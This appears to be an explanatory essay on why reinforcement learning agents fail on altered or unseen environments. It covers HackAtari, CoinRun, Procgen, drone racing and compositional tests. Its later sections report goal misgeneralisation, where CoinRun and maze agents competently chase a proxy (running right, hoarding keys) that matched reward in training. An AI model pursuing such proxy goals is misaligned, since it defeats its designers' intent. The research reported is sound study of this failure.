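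To return the ball, the agent has to move its own paddle to the right height. It can work out that height from the ball or from the opponent's paddle, and in ordinary play it can score using either cue. The opponent's paddle may be easier to use because it is bigger than the ball and moves only up and down. In the corridor example, the agent could likewise earn reward by using either the wall colour or the door.

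Looking inside the network doesn't easily settle which cue it uses. Importance maps highlight the parts of the screen that most affect the network's choice, but they don't show how the network combines them. In Pong, the maps highlight the ball and both paddles, so an observer would probably conclude that the agent was using everything a good player should watch.

The LazyEnemy alteration separates the two cues. Blüml and colleagues' program reads the memory cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed. While the ball is moving towards the agent, the program keeps resetting the opponent's height to its previous value, so the opponent stands still until the agent hits the ball. The ball and the agent's paddle work as before, and the opponent is easier to beat because it starts moving late.

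PPO's score fell from 18 to −15, and DQN's fell from 19 to −15. PPO's advantage over random play shrank from 38.6 points to 5.6, which gives 0.15 on the transfer measure. Some of the same researchers had already found in 2024 that hiding the opponent also hurts the agents, which is hard to explain if they are following the ball.

The test shows that these agents need the opponent to move as usual, but it doesn't show that they ignore the ball completely. A motionless opponent produces screens that never occurred in training, and these might disrupt even a network that uses both the ball and the opponent.

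IMPALA kept 90% of its advantage in the same test, though it started from a lower score. Its training had not rewarded it for following the ball either, so the method or the network seems to have led it to a better solution. Blüml and colleagues describe PPO's network as the standard small one in their main text but as IMPALA-style in an appendix, so we can't tell whether the network made the difference.

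### Agents that receive objects instead of pixels

A person looking at Pong sees two paddles and a ball, but the network has to find them among thousands of grey values. Blüml and colleagues therefore also tested object-centred agents, which use a separate program to pick out the objects first. These agents all learn with PPO, some from a simplified image and others from a list of object types and positions.

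Colour changes did these agents little harm, as expected, since their input contains little or no colour. With binary masks, which show only where the objects are, the agent scored about 96 in Boxing whether its boxer was white or red, while the score of PPO on ordinary images fell from 99 to −1. The mask agent also did better on LazyEnemy, where its score fell only from 19 to 12. However, it had trained for only 40 million frames. Longer training can make agents more specialised, so the shorter training may account for part of the improvement.

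Changes to how a game works were still a problem for the object-centred agents. None of them scored a point in Kangaroo when the monkeys and coconuts were removed, and their scores in Freeway ranged from 0 to 41 when the cars were stopped. SCoBots, which turn object positions into a decision tree, were the most robust and lost less than 30% of their score on 9 of the 15 games.

A follow-up from the same university suggests that these agents had been receiving object positions in an unhelpful form. In Asterix, the player collects cauldrons and avoids lyres. When the input gives each object's position on the screen, a cauldron just to the player's right produces different numbers in every row, so the network has to learn the same response many times. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) instead gave positions relative to the player, so that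 a cauldron just to the player's right produces the same numbers in every row.

Researchers trained two agents on 13 ordinary Atari games, with the same network and learning algorithm. One agent received screen positions and the other received positions relative to the player. On HackAtari's altered versions, the first lost 30% of its score and the second lost 4%. Neither had practised on any altered game, so a difference in incentive can't explain the result. But by deciding that distances from the player mattered, the researchers gave the second agent knowledge it would otherwise have had to learn.

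### Are the altered games easier for an agent?

Blüml and colleagues call an alteration a simplification if it doesn't lower people's scores. Such an alteration could still leave an agent with fewer ways to score than before.

In Kangaroo, the player controls a mother kangaroo who climbs towards her joey. Picking fruit, punching monkeys and reaching the joey all earn points. The agents scored well by putting fighting ahead of rescue, and PPO scored more than four times as much as a professional game tester. Removing the monkeys makes the climb safe but also removes the agents' main source of points, and the agents failed. This is one of the clearest cases of missing incentive in the collection, because the agents had learned to do what training rewarded most, which is no longer possible in the altered game. In Pong, by contrast, they failed because they had mistaken one cue for another.

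The altered Bank Heist replaces two banks with police cars and awards 50 points for each robbery, which hardly simplifies the game. All five agents tested on it scored 0, and people's scores also fell slightly, from 269 to 242. The new maze in Ms. Pac-Man is better described as a new level than an easier one. People kept 63% of their advantage over random play there, while PPO kept 2%.

Freeway is a much cleaner test, because stopping the cars doesn't change the reward. DQN's score fell from 27 to 0 and i-DQN's from 33 to 0. Farebrother and colleagues report that repeating one action is enough to score 23 in ordinary traffic, so an agent that just kept walking would probably have done well with the cars stopped. Where the cars stop also matters. PPO scored 39 in a version that stops them at the edge, better than in the ordinary game, but only 8 in the version that people played, where some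 of the cars stand elsewhere. Perhaps it had learned in training to wait whenever a car was near the chicken's path, and so kept waiting for a car that never moved.

The same group later rewrote more than 45 Atari games from scratch for *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026), so that they could change the rules directly instead of editing memory. They trained PPO on 15 of the ordinary games and tested it on altered ones. Its score fell on most of the alterations, including simplifications, so the HackAtari results are unlikely to come from a quirk of memory editing. But the problem of unfair alterations came up again. Delfosse and colleagues warn that some alterations change the goal, the difficulty or the best policy, which makes those results hard to compare with the rest. They recommend reporting changes to looks, rules and rewards separately.

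The 15 alterations in the comparison with people are also a selective sample. Blüml and colleagues chose ones on which most agents did worse and on which they expected people to do at least as well as before. The comparison proves that such cases exist and are easy to find, but we can't use it to estimate how often an arbitrary small change would worsen agents' performance but not people's.

### People who practised on one version

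These agents trained on a single unvaried game, so both explanations predict their failure. The comparison with people seems to favour a fundamental limit. The people had also practised on only one version, and nobody had rewarded them for preparing for others, yet most of them coped with altered ones. If people can transfer without the incentive, perhaps the agents lack some ability.

The strength of this argument depends on the details of the study. Blüml and colleagues recruited adults online. Each person practised the ordinary version of one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for a score for another 15 minutes, and then played the altered version for 15 minutes. They received £7 and could earn up to £3 more for good scores.

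The paper reports both 128 and 134 participants. According to the appendix, 160 people completed the study, and the team excluded those who had stopped playing properly or had technical trouble, leaving 128. The description of the experiment also gives 128, while 134 appears only once, in the results, without explanation. The published scores are therefore probably based on 128 people, or eight or nine per game.

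With so few players, many of the changes in individual games are uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals for the ordinary and altered scores overlap in 9 of the 15 games, including Pong and Breakout, though some of these changes could still be real because the same people played both versions. In Freeway, Kangaroo, River Raid and Seaquest, the improvement was so large that it is almost certainly real.

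Everyone played the altered version last, after at least 25 minutes of practice, which could account for some of the improvement. A second group that played the ordinary version twice would have shown how much. Practice alone is unlikely to explain a fivefold rise in River Raid, but it could easily explain three extra points in Pong.

The people were also beginners, who scored −15 in ordinary Pong, the same as PPO after its collapse. The agents had played for the equivalent of 38 days and had become far more specialised than anyone could in half an hour. Someone who has just grasped the basic idea of a game has learned few tricks that would stop working when the game changes. The peak and decline in Freeway suggest that an agent might also transfer better earlier in its training, though after only half an hour of play it would have learned almost nothing.

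Perhaps most importantly, the people had information the agents never received. Before playing, they saw a page explaining the aim of the game, how to score and what the keys do. The sample page for Freeway even states the alteration ("All cars are stopped"). Participants also had to identify the change, so it is unclear whether all of them saw such a notice. Either way, someone who has read that the kangaroo should rescue her joey knows what to do once the monkeys are gone, unlike an agent that has only ever received numerical rewards for punching them.

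### What people bring to a new game

The usual reply to the comparison is that people have practised on varied situations all their lives, just not during the study.

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much the resulting knowledge helps. They designed a small platform game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, fetches a key and opens a door. Then they made versions that looked different but had the same layout, rules and shortest route. They recruited 120 new players for each version and told them nothing about the goal.

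| What the changed version hid or altered | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original game) | 1.8 minutes |
| What each object is, by drawing it as a plain block | 4.3 minutes |
| Which surfaces can be walked on or climbed | 4.7 minutes |
| What each object is, by giving it a misleading picture | 6.1 minutes |
| That things which look alike behave alike | 7.6 minutes |
| Which blocks are objects at all | 7.7 minutes |
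| All the visual cues together | 20 minutes |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. With plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. Players of the original knew the order because they knew what keys are for. With all the visual cues hidden, players died about 40 times on average, compared with 3.3 in the original, and moved around almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers had to more than double the pay. Many players said they could finish only by memorising the game.

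So when people can't use what they already know, they memorise too. This supports the reply. Much of people's apparent talent for transfer in an ordinary Atari game could be knowledge they had before playing.

To check whether hiding the cues had simply made the screen more confusing, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent on similar versions of a smaller game, since the full one was too hard for it. The agent learned equally fast whether or not the objects were recognisable. It slowed down only when things that looked alike no longer behaved alike, and then it needed nearly twice as many actions. The researchers think this is because its convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in the image, which builds in one assumption, that things that look alike behave alike. People may instead have learned this assumption as infants.

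Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, the researchers placed a robot, a princess and some hidden rewards. People went straight to the princess, which ended the game, while an agent moving at random collected almost four times as much reward. People do well on altered games when the changes match what they expect of the world. Safe roads and peaceful jungles match those expectations, and an experimenter who picks changes that seem easy to people will tend to choose others that do too.

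The reply has two weaknesses. The experiment measured how fast people learn a new game, whereas HackAtari measures what they keep after an old one changes. People also learned much faster than the agent, even without the visual cues. The agent needed about 4 million actions to solve the smallest, simplest game in the study, which would take around 20 hours at the rate people pressed keys in that game. With every visual cue hidden, people finished a larger game in an average of 20 minutes, not counting those who gave up.

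Part of that remaining advantage must also come from experience. The players still knew that things fall, that the left arrow moves a character left and that games have goals. When Dubey and colleagues also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they could barely finish the game themselves, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. It is hard to say whether a better way of learning accounts for the rest. A fairer comparison would have people master a game with all these cues hidden, then change one thing and measure how much of their skill remains. Neither study tried this, so the human results don't yet give us more reason to blame a limit in how the agents learn than a lack of the experience that people already had.

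## Vary the training levels and keep the learner fixed

If lack of practice explains why the Atari agents failed on altered games, then training the same network on more levels, with the same algorithm and for the same time, should improve its performance on unseen levels. OpenAI researchers ran this test in 2018 on CoinRun, a platform game they built for the purpose.

### CoinRun

In CoinRun, a character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle ends the episode, and the coin is the only reward. The level generator has about 4 billion seeds, so it can always supply levels that an agent has never played. (An agent could do well by running right without ever looking for the coin, a weakness that a later experiment exposed by moving the coin.)

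Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained eight agents on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and a ninth on an unlimited supply. All of them learned with PPO for 256 million steps, or about 2 million episodes. The agent with 100 levels therefore played each one about 20,000 times, and the agent with 16,000 levels played each one about 125 times. (The company's announcement, OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, gives "thousands to millions" of plays per level, which is too high for a total of 2 million.)

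The team ran the whole experiment with two networks. The "Nature" network is the small three-layer design from the 2015 DQN paper in *Nature*. The IMPALA network is deeper and has residual blocks, groups of layers with a bypass that carries their input forward unchanged. It comes from the IMPALA agent that played the altered Atari games, but here the team trained it with PPO. The scores are percentages of levels completed, averaged over five runs.

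| Training levels | Nature, training | Nature, unseen | IMPALA, training | IMPALA, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

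With the IMPALA network, the share of unseen levels the agent solves rises from 66.6% to 97.8% as the training set grows from 100 to 16,000 levels, and the 33-point gap between training and unseen levels nearly disappears. Only the number of training levels changed, so the agent trained on 100 levels did not fail because PPO or the network was incapable of general play. The incentive explanation predicts this result.

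The agent trained on unlimited levels had the strongest incentive to generalise, because memorising a level was useless if it never came back. The IMPALA agent trained on 4,000 levels completed 95.9% of unseen levels, although it could have earned full reward in training by memorising. As with the hundred wallpapered corridors, whether an agent generalises when its reward doesn't require it depends on the learner's inductive bias.

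With 500 training levels, the Nature network scored 10 points less than the IMPALA network on unseen levels, and with 4,000 it scored 17 points less. It needed between 4,000 and 8,000 levels to match the IMPALA network's score with 500. Even with unlimited levels, it didn't quite reach the IMPALA network's score with 2,000. Both networks trained on the same levels with the same reward, so these differences come from the architecture.

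But with only 100 levels, the two networks did equally badly. The better architecture helped only when the agent had enough levels to learn from. Going from 500 levels to 4,000 added 16 points for the IMPALA network, compared with 8 for the Nature network. So it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the original failure was due to incentive, since the answer changes from row to row.

The Nature network's training score also fell from 99.5 to about 89 as the number of training levels grew, which is one sign of a limit in the learner. The network may have been too small to handle the variety, or it may just have learned slowly. Cobbe and colleagues found that the IMPALA network learned much faster than the Nature network on unlimited levels. They trained both for the same number of steps, so a longer run might have narrowed the difference.

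They also tried some standard remedies for overfitting (learning the training examples too specifically), using the IMPALA network and 500 training levels. Penalising large weights noticeably reduced the gap, and randomly switching off parts of the network reduced it somewhat less. Covering parts of the screen with coloured rectangles also helped, as did batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. Combining the weight penalty, the rectangles and the normalisation was only slightly better than using one alone, so all three may treat the same problem.

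Randomness in the agent's actions helped more than any of these. Replacing some of its chosen actions with random ones worked about as well as rewarding it for varying its choices. But random actions change more than the learner, because they also expose the agent to more situations within each level, as random opening moves did for the Amidar agent.

### Closed gaps and low scores

The team repeated the test on a harder game, CoinRun-Platforms, which scatters several coins across a larger level with moving monsters. Each coin earns 1 point, and collecting them all earns another 9. The agents used the IMPALA network with an added LSTM, a type of memory, and trained for 2 billion steps.

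| Training levels | 100 | 400 | 1,600 | 6,400 | 25,600 | 102,400 | 409,600 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on training levels | 14.0 | 12.2 | 10.4 | 11.7 | 12.2 | 13.8 | 15.2 | 16.0 |
| Score on unseen levels | 2.2 | 5.7 | 8.9 | 11.4 | 12.2 | 13.8 | 15.2 | 15.9 |

At 25,600 levels the gap has closed, but this doesn't mean the problem is solved, because both scores are still only about 12. They rise together to about 16 as the number of levels grows. Even 16 is well below the average of 20 that the agent reached with unlimited levels and about 6 billion steps of training.

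As the number of training levels grows, training scores first fall, as they usually do in supervised learning when there is more to fit, and then recover. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the recovery to an accidental curriculum, since a large set includes easier levels that teach skills the agent can use on harder ones. If so, with enough levels, general skill produced higher training scores than memorising did.

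In a third game, RandomMazes, the agent sees only the 9 by 9 patch of cells around itself. With 1,000 training mazes, it solved 92% of those and 68% of unseen ones. With 16,000, it still did almost 12 points worse on unseen mazes. With 128,000, the same network solved 99.1% of both. An experimenter who stopped at 16,000 mazes might have blamed the network, and Cobbe and colleagues did wonder whether LSTMs were suited to the task.

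So training on too few levels can make a failure look permanent when more levels would fix it. But 128,000 mazes is a remarkably large number to need. A learner with a better inductive bias would presumably have found a general way to explore long before memorising became impractical. The number of levels an agent needs therefore depends partly on its learner, even when more levels eventually close the gap.

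### Procgen

Results from one game might not hold for others, so in December 2019 OpenAI released Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes a revised CoinRun. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) trained PPO with the IMPALA network on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels of each game. According to OpenAI's release announcement, *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), agents needed to train on 500 to 1,000 levels of every game before they could generalise to new ones, and on as many as 10,000 levels of some games to close the generalisation gap.

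With 500 training levels, most games still had a large gap between scores on training levels and scores on unseen ones. In some of the others, the gap was small only because the agents also played badly on the training levels. Cobbe and colleagues again found that training scores rose in many of the games as they added levels, once the training set was large enough.

Some agents trained on a fixed sequence of levels that imitated the usual Atari set-up. Each episode began at level one, and the agent moved to the next level when it completed the current one. In most games, agents learned to get through the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. Tests with the levels in random order showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general, even though their training scores suggested good progress.

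Procgen also provides a baseline for interpreting the CoinRun results. For every game, the researchers trained a policy with the screen blanked out to measure what an agent can score without seeing anything. In CoinRun, this blind policy earned 5 points out of 10, reaching the coin in about half the levels. In Leaper, a game like Frogger, it earned 1.5 out of 10 at the harder setting. A score of 5 is therefore no better than playing blind in CoinRun, but well above the blind score in Leaper.

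This changes how the first row of the CoinRun table looks. An agent that completes 99.4% of its training levels and 66.6% of unseen ones seems to have kept two thirds of its ability. If blind play completes 50%, the transfer measure with blind play as the baseline gives

$$\frac{66.6 - 50}{99.4 - 50} \approx 0.34$$

so the agent kept only a third of what it had learned. With 500 levels the figure is 0.62, and with 16,000 it is 0.99. The blind score comes from the revised game, so these figures are approximate.

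Besides rewarding general play, varied levels made it easier to start learning. In eight of the games, the researchers trained PPO on a single difficult level. After 200 million steps its average return was 0, because it had never found the reward by chance. A varied set includes easy levels, where an agent can earn its first rewards and learn something useful for the others. So when more levels help, some of the improvement usually attributed to the incentive may come from better practice conditions.

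Varied levels could also make training harder. Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, learned nothing worthwhile at first. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the varied levels made its gradients too noisy, the difficulty Jang describes. Averaging gradients over eight parallel copies greatly improved its play. PPO was more consistent across the games. The Nature network almost completely failed to train. IMPALA networks with two or four times as many channels per layer trained faster and generalised better than the standard one.

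A 2020 NeurIPS competition lets us compare the effects of more levels and a better learner. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes how ten finalists trained agents on the 16 public games and four hidden ones. They trained each agent for 8 million steps with 200 levels per game, and again for 8 million steps with no limit on levels. A score of 0 represents blind play, and 1 represents roughly the best possible play.

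| Entry | 200 training levels | Unlimited training levels |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline (PPO) | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Second place with 200 levels (tuned PPO) | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Winner (PPG, a successor to PPO) | 0.61 | 0.77 |

Removing the limit on levels raised the baseline's score by 0.17, while the winning entry raised it by 0.41 without any extra levels. The winner's agents trained on 200 levels beat the baseline's agents trained on unlimited levels. The second-placed team achieved most of the winner's gain by tuning PPO's settings, adjusting the size of the network and penalising large weights. It found no benefit from altering the images or using batch normalisation, though both had helped in CoinRun.

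The short training exaggerates the importance of the learner, since 8 million steps is a small fraction of the 200 million in the original experiments and favours methods that learn fast. But speed can't be the whole difference. Restricting agents to 200 levels cost the baseline 46% of its score and the winner only 21%, so the winning method also got more general skill out of the same few levels. (Teams could enter different programs for the two conditions, which makes these percentages a little uncertain.)

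### Combining familiar parts

New levels of CoinRun are fairly similar to old ones. A harder test is whether a network can combine parts it has learned in ways that weren't in its training, and critics of neural networks have long doubted that it can. For example, a person who understands "find a box" and "find something that is not a chair" also understands "find something that is not a box".

Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, tested this in a simulated room. Their agent saw the room from its own viewpoint, received a written instruction and had 26 actions for moving and handling objects. The network was ordinary, with three layers for vision and LSTMs for the instruction and for memory.

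In the negation test, the agent learned to find every object by name, but it practised "find something that is not a …" with only some of the names. The experimenters then tested it on "not" with the remaining names. The room contained two objects, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Names practised with "not" | Accuracy in training | Accuracy with the remaining names |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
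| 40 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

When trained on six names, the agent did worse than chance, often going to the object it should have avoided. Hill and colleagues suspect that it had learned "not a box" as a reference to the other objects in its training set, which doesn't help with unfamiliar combinations. When trained on 100 names, an agent of the same design applied "not" correctly to new names most of the time. Its margin over the 0.5 expected from guessing was about two thirds as large on new names as in training. A researcher who had tried only six names could easily have concluded that such networks can't learn negation.

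The agent combined verbs with objects more easily. After learning to find a set of objects and lift some of them, it lifted the rest almost perfectly. After learning to lift everything and put some objects on a bed or tray, it put the others in the right place more than 90% of the time. Hill and colleagues point out that lifting in this simulator hardly depends on an object's shape, so the agent could reuse nearly the same movements.

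Changing the environment helped too, as more varied instructions had. The researchers built the putting task both in the 3D room and in a flat grid world seen from above, with three objects for training and seven for the test. Test accuracy was 0.63 in the room but only 0.40 in the grid. When they made the grid's view scroll with the agent, accuracy rose to 0.60, even though the agent found the training task harder.

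The instructions, the reward for following them and the type of network were the same in both versions of the grid, so a new incentive can't explain this improvement. Control experiments ruled out the narrower field of view as the cause. The scrolling view probably helped because it always shows the agent in the same place, which gives the agent the same advantage as the Atari agents that received positions relative to the player.

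In another comparison, an agent that could walk around learned from reward to pick out objects by colour and shape. Its accuracy on new combinations was 1.00. A classifier with almost the same network learned the same instructions by supervised learning from single still images, and reached 0.80. The agent had more varied data because it saw each object from many angles. At least in this case, learning from reward didn't prevent good generalisation.

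Hill and colleagues did not test changing the incentive while keeping the agent's experience the same. Lake and Baroni (2023) came closer with a language experiment in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They trained a standard transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to translate commands into actions. For example, "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. In one test, the training data included "jump" only once, by itself. The network then had to handle commands such as "jump around right twice and walk thrice".

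After ordinary training, the network got 99.27% of the "jump" commands wrong, although it made no errors on new commands of the kind it had trained on. Lake and Baroni then trained a transformer by metalearning. In each episode they reshuffled the words' meanings and provided a few examples that showed the new meanings, so the network could succeed only by inferring the meanings from the examples and combining them. It got 0.22% of the "jump" commands wrong. In two other tests with new combinations of known words, metalearning cut the error rates from 51% and 100% to below 0.1%.

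The network's structure was the same in both cases, except for a change in how it processed the examples to handle longer inputs. So a standard transformer can combine words in this way, but ordinary training hadn't led it to. This strongly supports what Irie and Lake call the Problem of Incentive and Practice.

Lake and Baroni also compared metalearned transformers with people, using a small invented language. Twenty-five people studied 14 examples and then answered 10 new questions. They gave the exact answer 80.7% of the time, and a transformer that had practised combining what it learned from examples did so 82.4% of the time. A second transformer practised only copying, because every question in its training episodes repeated one of the examples. Lake and Baroni scored each model by how well it predicted the people's answers, with higher scores being better. The transformer that practised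 combining scored −358, the one that practised copying scored −1,586, and uniform guessing scored −1,927. Training on many episodes was not enough without practice at combining.

The metalearned network in the command tests improved only on the kinds of problems it had practiced. It got every answer wrong when the correct output was longer than any in training or the sentence had a new structure. It was also given the correct answer to every training question, which an agent learning from reward is not, so we can't assume that reinforcement learning would do as well with the same episodes.

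### Drone racing on unseen tracks

A recent drone-racing test on real hardware used reinforcement learning throughout. In this task, a policy has to fly a quadcopter through a series of gates as fast as possible. Policies trained on a single track can beat human champions on that track, but they usually crash immediately on a new one. In *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, Green, Xing and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train one policy on 96 simulated tracks at a time. When the policy's reward on a track stopped changing, the program replaced that track with a new one. It made about 3,000 replacements in all.

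They tested it in simulation on 40 unseen tracks, nine designed by people and 31 produced by the training generator. The policy completed a lap without crashing in 69.8% of attempts. The best earlier method for unseen tracks managed 2.4%, and policies trained on one track managed 0.0%. A version that relied on camera images with some motion data succeeded in 60.8%. Without further training, the main policy flew a real drone around four of the human-designed tracks and completed all of them. A motion-capture system supplied the drone's position.

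The single-track policies had memorised a flight path. When Green and colleagues added a gate on the path that one policy already flew, the drone passed through the gate and then crashed. Another policy turned the wrong way at the first gate of a new track because its training track had required that turn.

To find out which parts of the training mattered, the team removed or replaced them one at a time. They scored each policy by dividing 1 by its fastest lap time in seconds on each track, counting a crash as 0, and averaging across tracks. A drone whose fastest lap was 4 seconds on every track would score 0.25. The full method scored 0.165.

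| Change in training | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Place gates at random instead of along a smooth curve | Falls from 0.165 to 0.081 |
| Remove the penalty on large weights | Falls from 0.165 to about 0.11 |
| Replace tracks when progress stops, instead of keeping the same 96 | Rises by 10% |
| Replace tracks at random times, instead of keeping the same 96 | Falls by 3% |
| Add an LSTM memory | Falls from 0.165 to 0.143 |

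(The 0.11 is inferred from the track-replacement experiments, which ran without the penalty.)

Training on more tracks did not always help. Replacing tracks at random made the agent slightly worse, though a 3% difference could be chance. Replacing them when progress stopped worked only modestly better than keeping the same 96 tracks. The kind of track mattered much more. Gates placed at random can make a track impossible to fly or teach the agent little, whereas gates placed along a smooth curve guarantee a sensible path. However, most of the test tracks also came from the smooth-curve generator, so the agent trained on random gates faced a less familiar test, which probably explains part of its low score.

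The weight penalty seems to have raised the score by about half, even though it added no tracks and no reward for flying new ones. As in CoinRun, varied training gave the agent an incentive and an opportunity to learn general skills, and changing the learner then helped it learn them.

In simulation, the general policy was 9% slower than a specialist on one of the four tracks and 37% slower on another. But when Green and colleagues trained it further on a single track, it matched or beat the specialist after about a quarter of the training the specialist had needed. An agent that instead trained on the four tracks one after another lost its ability to fly each track as soon as it moved on to the next, as Irie and Lake would expect.

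The policy still failed in 30% of attempts on unseen tracks, and longer training brought no significant improvement. The cause could be a limit of the learner, or some of the tracks may be very hard. Training a specialist on each of the 40 tracks would help show which, but Green and colleagues trained specialists for only the four tracks they flew on hardware. They also haven't yet tested the policy on different families of tracks, or with moving gates or new obstacles.

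## Test on features that training never varied

The unseen CoinRun levels and most of the unseen drone tracks came from the same generators as the training ones, so any feature a generator held fixed in training was also fixed in the tests. Cobbe and colleagues always put CoinRun's coin at the far right, so an agent could complete 98% of unseen levels without learning anything about coins.

Moving the coin is a harder test, but a failure would not settle the dispute, because both explanations predict it. The experimenter learns more by training the same learner with the coin in varied positions and testing again. If the agent still fails, the learner is probably the problem. If it succeeds, the experimenter can change something else that never varied, such as the coin's colour. If the agent copes with the new colour, it has learned more from the varied positions than its reward required.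 Otherwise, it probably needs practice with each feature separately, and nobody can list every feature that might change after training.

### The moved coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used PPO and a network based on IMPALA's to train agents on 100,000 ordinary CoinRun levels. They then tested the agents with the coin in random places that the agents could reach. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

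An agent that ignores coins will still bump into some of them, so the raw score hides much of the failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, an agent trained in the same way collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different algorithm and network in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). When they made the coin invisible as a check, their agent's reward hardly changed.

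Langosco's team then trained a series of agents, moving the coin in different shares of the training levels. The shares were 0, 2, 3, 6 and 11%, according to *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), an early version of the same paper. Moving the coin in 2% of levels cut the rate at which agents ran past it to roughly a third, and larger shares reduced it further. The learner was the same throughout, so the original failure did not come from an inability to learn about coins.

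Shah, Varma and colleagues changed how far the coin could move instead of how often. When it could be anywhere in the last 20% of each training level, the agents learned to collect it anywhere in a level. A little variation therefore helped them generalise well beyond the positions they had seen. Neither team tested the agents with a recoloured coin, which would have shown whether the benefit extended to a different feature.

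In a maze game, slightly varying the goal's location during training did not stop agents from relying on it. Langosco's team first trained agents to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner. When the team moved the cheese, the agents still went to the corner. The team then trained new agents with the cheese placed at random in a region around that corner, making the region larger for each agent. Performance on fully random mazes improved, but the agents kept using location as a shortcut until the region was quite large. The shortcut may have persisted because heading for the corner still brings an agent close to the cheese when the region is small.

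### Losing a skill or pursuing the wrong goal

An agent can fail in an unfamiliar level because it loses its skill. In a talk about their work, Langosco and colleagues gave the example of a CoinRun agent that fails when the screen's contrast changes. The agents that ran past the coin kept their skill but used it to reach the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues a goal that matched the reward in training but no longer does.

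To make the distinction precise, they compare two explanations of the path $\tau$ that an agent takes. Under one explanation, the agent is pursuing some reward function $R$. Under the other, it is following a fixed rule $d$ that links what it observes to an action, without any goal. The probability of the path under each explanation is

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

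where $\eta$ is the probability given to each reward function or rule beforehand. A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if its reward is low and, on average, $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$.

The team checked the definition on scripted paths through a grid of 20 by 20 squares. The probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for a path that led straight to the goal's old position and 0.07 for one that wandered at random until it met a memorised route. The sums quickly become too big to calculate in larger environments, so the team had to judge from behaviour in CoinRun.

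The agents might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, where the coin had always been, or just moving right. The team tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall. It kept going in all 114 episodes in which it got that far, so "move right" describes the policy better. But the agent's value function gave its highest estimates just before the wall, with no discernible difference whether or not a coin was there. The policy and the value function had learned different shortcuts in the same training run, which suggests that it is hard to predict what an agent will learn.

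These failures are also hard to blame on a general inability to transfer. After a single training run, the same agent coped with new arrangements of obstacles but failed with new coin positions. Shah's rule about varied features predicts this result, because the obstacles had varied in training and the coin's position had not.

However, the rule doesn't predict which shortcut an agent will take. In another maze experiment, the target was always a yellow diagonal line during training. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent had to choose between the right colour and the right shape. It went to the yellow gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training had made colour more important than shape, so the preference must have come from the network or the learning algorithm.

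A shortcut can also be a useful step towards the real goal. Langosco's team rewarded agents for opening chests in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. Each chest needed a key, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the key icons in a corner of the screen, which show what the player is carrying.

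### When the right goal earns too little extra reward

Why should 2% of levels be enough in one game and not in another? Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, looked at how much reward an agent loses by following a shortcut. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that the shortcut fails in a share $\alpha$ of the training levels. Following it everywhere lowers the average return by at most $\alpha$. Training never finds exactly the best policy, so suppose that it stops once the average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. If

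$$\alpha \le \varepsilon$$

then a policy that always follows the shortcut is good enough for training to stop there. For example, if the shortcut fails in 1% of levels, it costs at most 0.01, and training that gets within 0.02 of the best return may never remove it. The proof shows only that this outcome is possible. Whether it happens depends on the learner's inductive bias.

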